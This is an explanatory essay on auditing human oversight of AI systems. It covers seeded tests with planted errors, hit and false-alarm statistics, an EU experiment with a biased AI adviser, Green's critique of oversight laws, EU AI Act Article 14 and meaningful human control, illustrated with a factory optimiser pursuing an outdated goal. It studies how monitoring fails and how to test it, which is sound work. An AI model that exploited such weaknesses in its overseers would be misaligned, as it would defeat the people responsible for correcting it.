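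The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the owner is worried about. In a study by Beck and colleagues, people checking emissions figures caught typing errors far more often than errors that took knowledge of the rules to spot, so a test of misplaced decimal points would make the supervisor look far better than they are. The auditor should also spread the planted mistakes over whole shifts and busy periods, and keep them rare, because people who know that half the schedules are fake will probably look harder than usual.

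The auditor also has to count false alarms, since a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake. Suppose the supervisor stops 27 of 30 schedules with planted mistakes, a hit rate of 90 per cent, and objects to 4 of 60 sound ones, a false alarm rate of about 7 per cent. With one schedule a day, the company can expect about two needless objections a month. If each halted the line, they would cost EUR 20,000 at the EUR 10,000 per halt assumed earlier. If the supervisor slowed the line instead, they would cost only EUR 1,000.

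The same two rates give the weight of the supervisor's yes. This supervisor approves 93.3 per cent of sound schedules and 10 per cent of bad ones. A sound schedule is therefore about 9 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, so a yes has a weight of about 9.

### How many planted cases are enough

A perfect score on a short test can be luck. If an overseer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted cases is:

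> (1 − m)^n

An overseer who misses one mistake in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of catching all 30 mistakes in a test. Statisticians usually define the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence as the highest miss rate that would produce a result this good at least 5 per cent of the time.

| Planted cases | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | About 10% |
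| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Thirty cases are therefore enough to expose an overseer who approves nearly everything, but not to show that one is very reliable. In the earlier example, a yes to full output needed a weight of at least 16.8. To reach that weight, a manager who approves 95 per cent of what the company wants would have to approve less than 5.7 per cent of what it doesn't want. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, the manager would have to reject all of 52 planted proposals.

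When overseers do badly, a large sample mainly makes the estimate more precise. Of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, 143 caught the dangerous command, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11.5 to 15.7 per cent. Even at the upper end, about 84 per cent would miss the command.

These ranges account only for chance, not for the possibility that planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones or that the overseer was unusually alert that month. An auditor who tests ten supervisors on three cases each gets a reasonable idea of how the group performs, but one of the ten might still be approving everything.

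### Professionals overseeing a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran something close to a large seeded test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, published in 2024.

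Another 528 people had already played the part of applicants. They added numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version ignored both gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the two versions or no advice. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

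The professionals followed the fair version no more than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely, choosing a clearly higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals discriminated somewhat against men. With the fair version they no longer did, and with the generic version they discriminated against women instead. The fair version didn't remove the bias over nationality.

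Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals often rejected the system's advice but failed to filter out the discrimination. An auditor who saw only how often they disagreed with it might have thought the oversight was working.

All the overseers of the generic version had received a warning about its flaw, so a warning evidently isn't enough. The experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because no group used the generic version without one. Most participants would also have earned more by following either version, so they had a financial reason to accept biased advice. The task, choosing people to add up numbers, also differs greatly from real hiring.

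The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even when their own view of fairness differed. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A supervisor at the factory who thinks head office has chosen a bad goal is in much the same position.

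There is still little direct evidence from workplaces. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by people, by AI and by people with AI assistance. The more recent experiments described earlier, on emissions figures, permission prompts and an assistant's daily errands, also found that overseers let many mistakes through. The number they missed depended a good deal on the task and on what the screen showed, which is a reason to test the actual overseer instead of relying on a figure from a study.

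### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, and argues that requiring people to oversee a system could make matters worse if they often fail to correct it. Twenty of the 41 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

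Green thinks none of these offers reliable protection. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and he cites evidence that American judges often detain defendants despite advice to release them. None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight define it, and the remedies they suggest, such as explaining the system's reasoning, can make people trust wrong answers more.

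Green's larger objection is that the overseer makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

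The overseer also gets the blame. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the investigators hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without democratic approval. If an algorithm doesn't account for something essential, the agency should fix it or drop it rather than rely on staff to compensate.

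Overseers do sometimes correct mistakes. Green himself cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better designs could help, such as having people decide before they see the advice, but says how far such changes can improve oversight is an open question. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argues from its research on lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also thought they were better than the AI at judging individual cases, though most would have earned more by following it.

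Another reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, where an algorithm may well be more accurate than the person checking it. But a supervisor who sees a warehouse full of unsold bottles has information the optimiser lacks or ignores. People may therefore be better at noticing that a goal has gone wrong than at correcting individual predictions, although few experiments have tested this.

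Institutional review could also become a formality. Officials who want a new system can write a persuasive justification, and the public may not have time to read it. A private factory would need a substitute for democratic approval, such as a board whose members don't earn bonuses based on output.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or causes more. This fits Green's demand for evidence without assuming that overseers will fail, and it is the most useful position for an auditor. Green is still right that a failed test should lead to more than extra training for the supervisor. A company that wouldn't run the optimiser unsupervised shouldn't run it with a supervisor who can't catch its mistakes.

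### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
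| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that someone could reasonably foresee. |
| 14(3) | The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both. |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and spot problems. |
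| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. |
| 14(5) | When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it finds the rule disproportionate. |

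Everything in 14(4) applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a given system needs.

Article 14 covers some of the auditor's five conditions much better than others. Clauses (a) and (c) deal with information and understanding, and (d) and (e) deal with authority. The article never mentions time, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in 40 seconds. It addresses willingness only through awareness of automation bias, and a supervisor can be aware of the bias and still approve everything because halting the line would upset the manager.

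Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers and so doesn't deal properly with design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual but has little influence over how many approvals a deployer expects in an hour. They also point out that a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a training course took place, but would need something like a seeded test to find out whether it changed anyone's decisions.

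Article 14 doesn't require such a test or set a minimum hit rate. Walter's brief and an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for testing while the Act was still a proposal.

### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

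| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that date. An auditor should therefore ask when a system entered service and how it has changed since. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and on the deployer's duties in Article 26.

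The bottle factory's optimiser would probably not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that only optimise performance. A system intended to stop the line to protect a worker's hands would have a safety function. The Commission has to write separate rules for AI of that kind in machinery, which must reflect the Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

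Article 14's list of risks also leaves out ordinary financial loss. The company could lose EUR 360,000 on unsold bottles without putting anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The company's owner can still use the article as a checklist, but the law is unlikely to require it.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose a different standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were responding mainly to the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" but disagreed about what that meant. They argue that meaningful control has two conditions, and that neither requires someone to watch the system constantly.

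The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the company wants bottles to sell, the line should slow down when sales fall. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

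| Arrangement in the factory | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximise output", approved by a manager who never thought about stock | Fails | Fails |
| "Maximise output", approved by a manager who expected the surplus but wanted the bonus | Fails | Probably met |
| The revised 30-day goal, copied from another factory by someone who can't explain it | Largely met | Fails |
| The revised 30-day goal, written and tested by a manager who can explain it | Largely met | Met |

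Any of these arrangements could include a supervisor with a stop button, so a company could satisfy Article 14's clauses on overriding and stopping even if its optimiser took no account of why the company wanted bottles. An optimiser could also track the company's reasons well with nobody able to stop it, which would be dangerous if it later went wrong.

An auditor can test tracking by lowering sales in a simulation and seeing whether the schedule changes. To test tracing, the auditor can ask each person who approved the goal what the system will do if sales fall, and whether they would accept responsibility for the result.

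But tracking depends on whose reasons count. The second arrangement does respond to the reasons of a manager who wants a bonus. It fails only because the optimiser is supposed to serve the company, so the auditor has to establish whom the optimiser should serve before starting the test.

### Whether anyone has to check the goal

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to ask whether the company still wants what it asked for. It refers to a system's operation and output, and takes the "intended purpose" as given. The overseer has to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, but an optimiser that fills the warehouse as instructed is performing as expected.

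Green's proposal comes closer, because an agency would have to justify using the algorithm for that decision at all. But the approval comes before adoption, and a goal that was sensible then can become harmful when sales fall. Tracking covers this change, since a system that keeps making unwanted bottles no longer responds to the owner's reasons. But tracking is a condition on the system and doesn't assign anyone the job of checking.

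The auditor therefore has to look for that check separately. The company should be able to show who last compared the goal with the owner's purpose, when they did it and which sales figures they used. To test the result, the auditor can ask the owner to write down what the factory should achieve this month without looking at the current goal. The auditor can then compare the owner's answer with that goal.

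Seeded tests need the same care. Suppose the factory still runs on "maximise output", and the auditor counts any departure from this goal as a mistake. The auditor plants a schedule for 80,000 bottles a day, the supervisor rejects it for making too few, and the auditor records a hit. To avoid this, the owner has to decide which schedules are wrong based on what the company wants, not on the stated goal.
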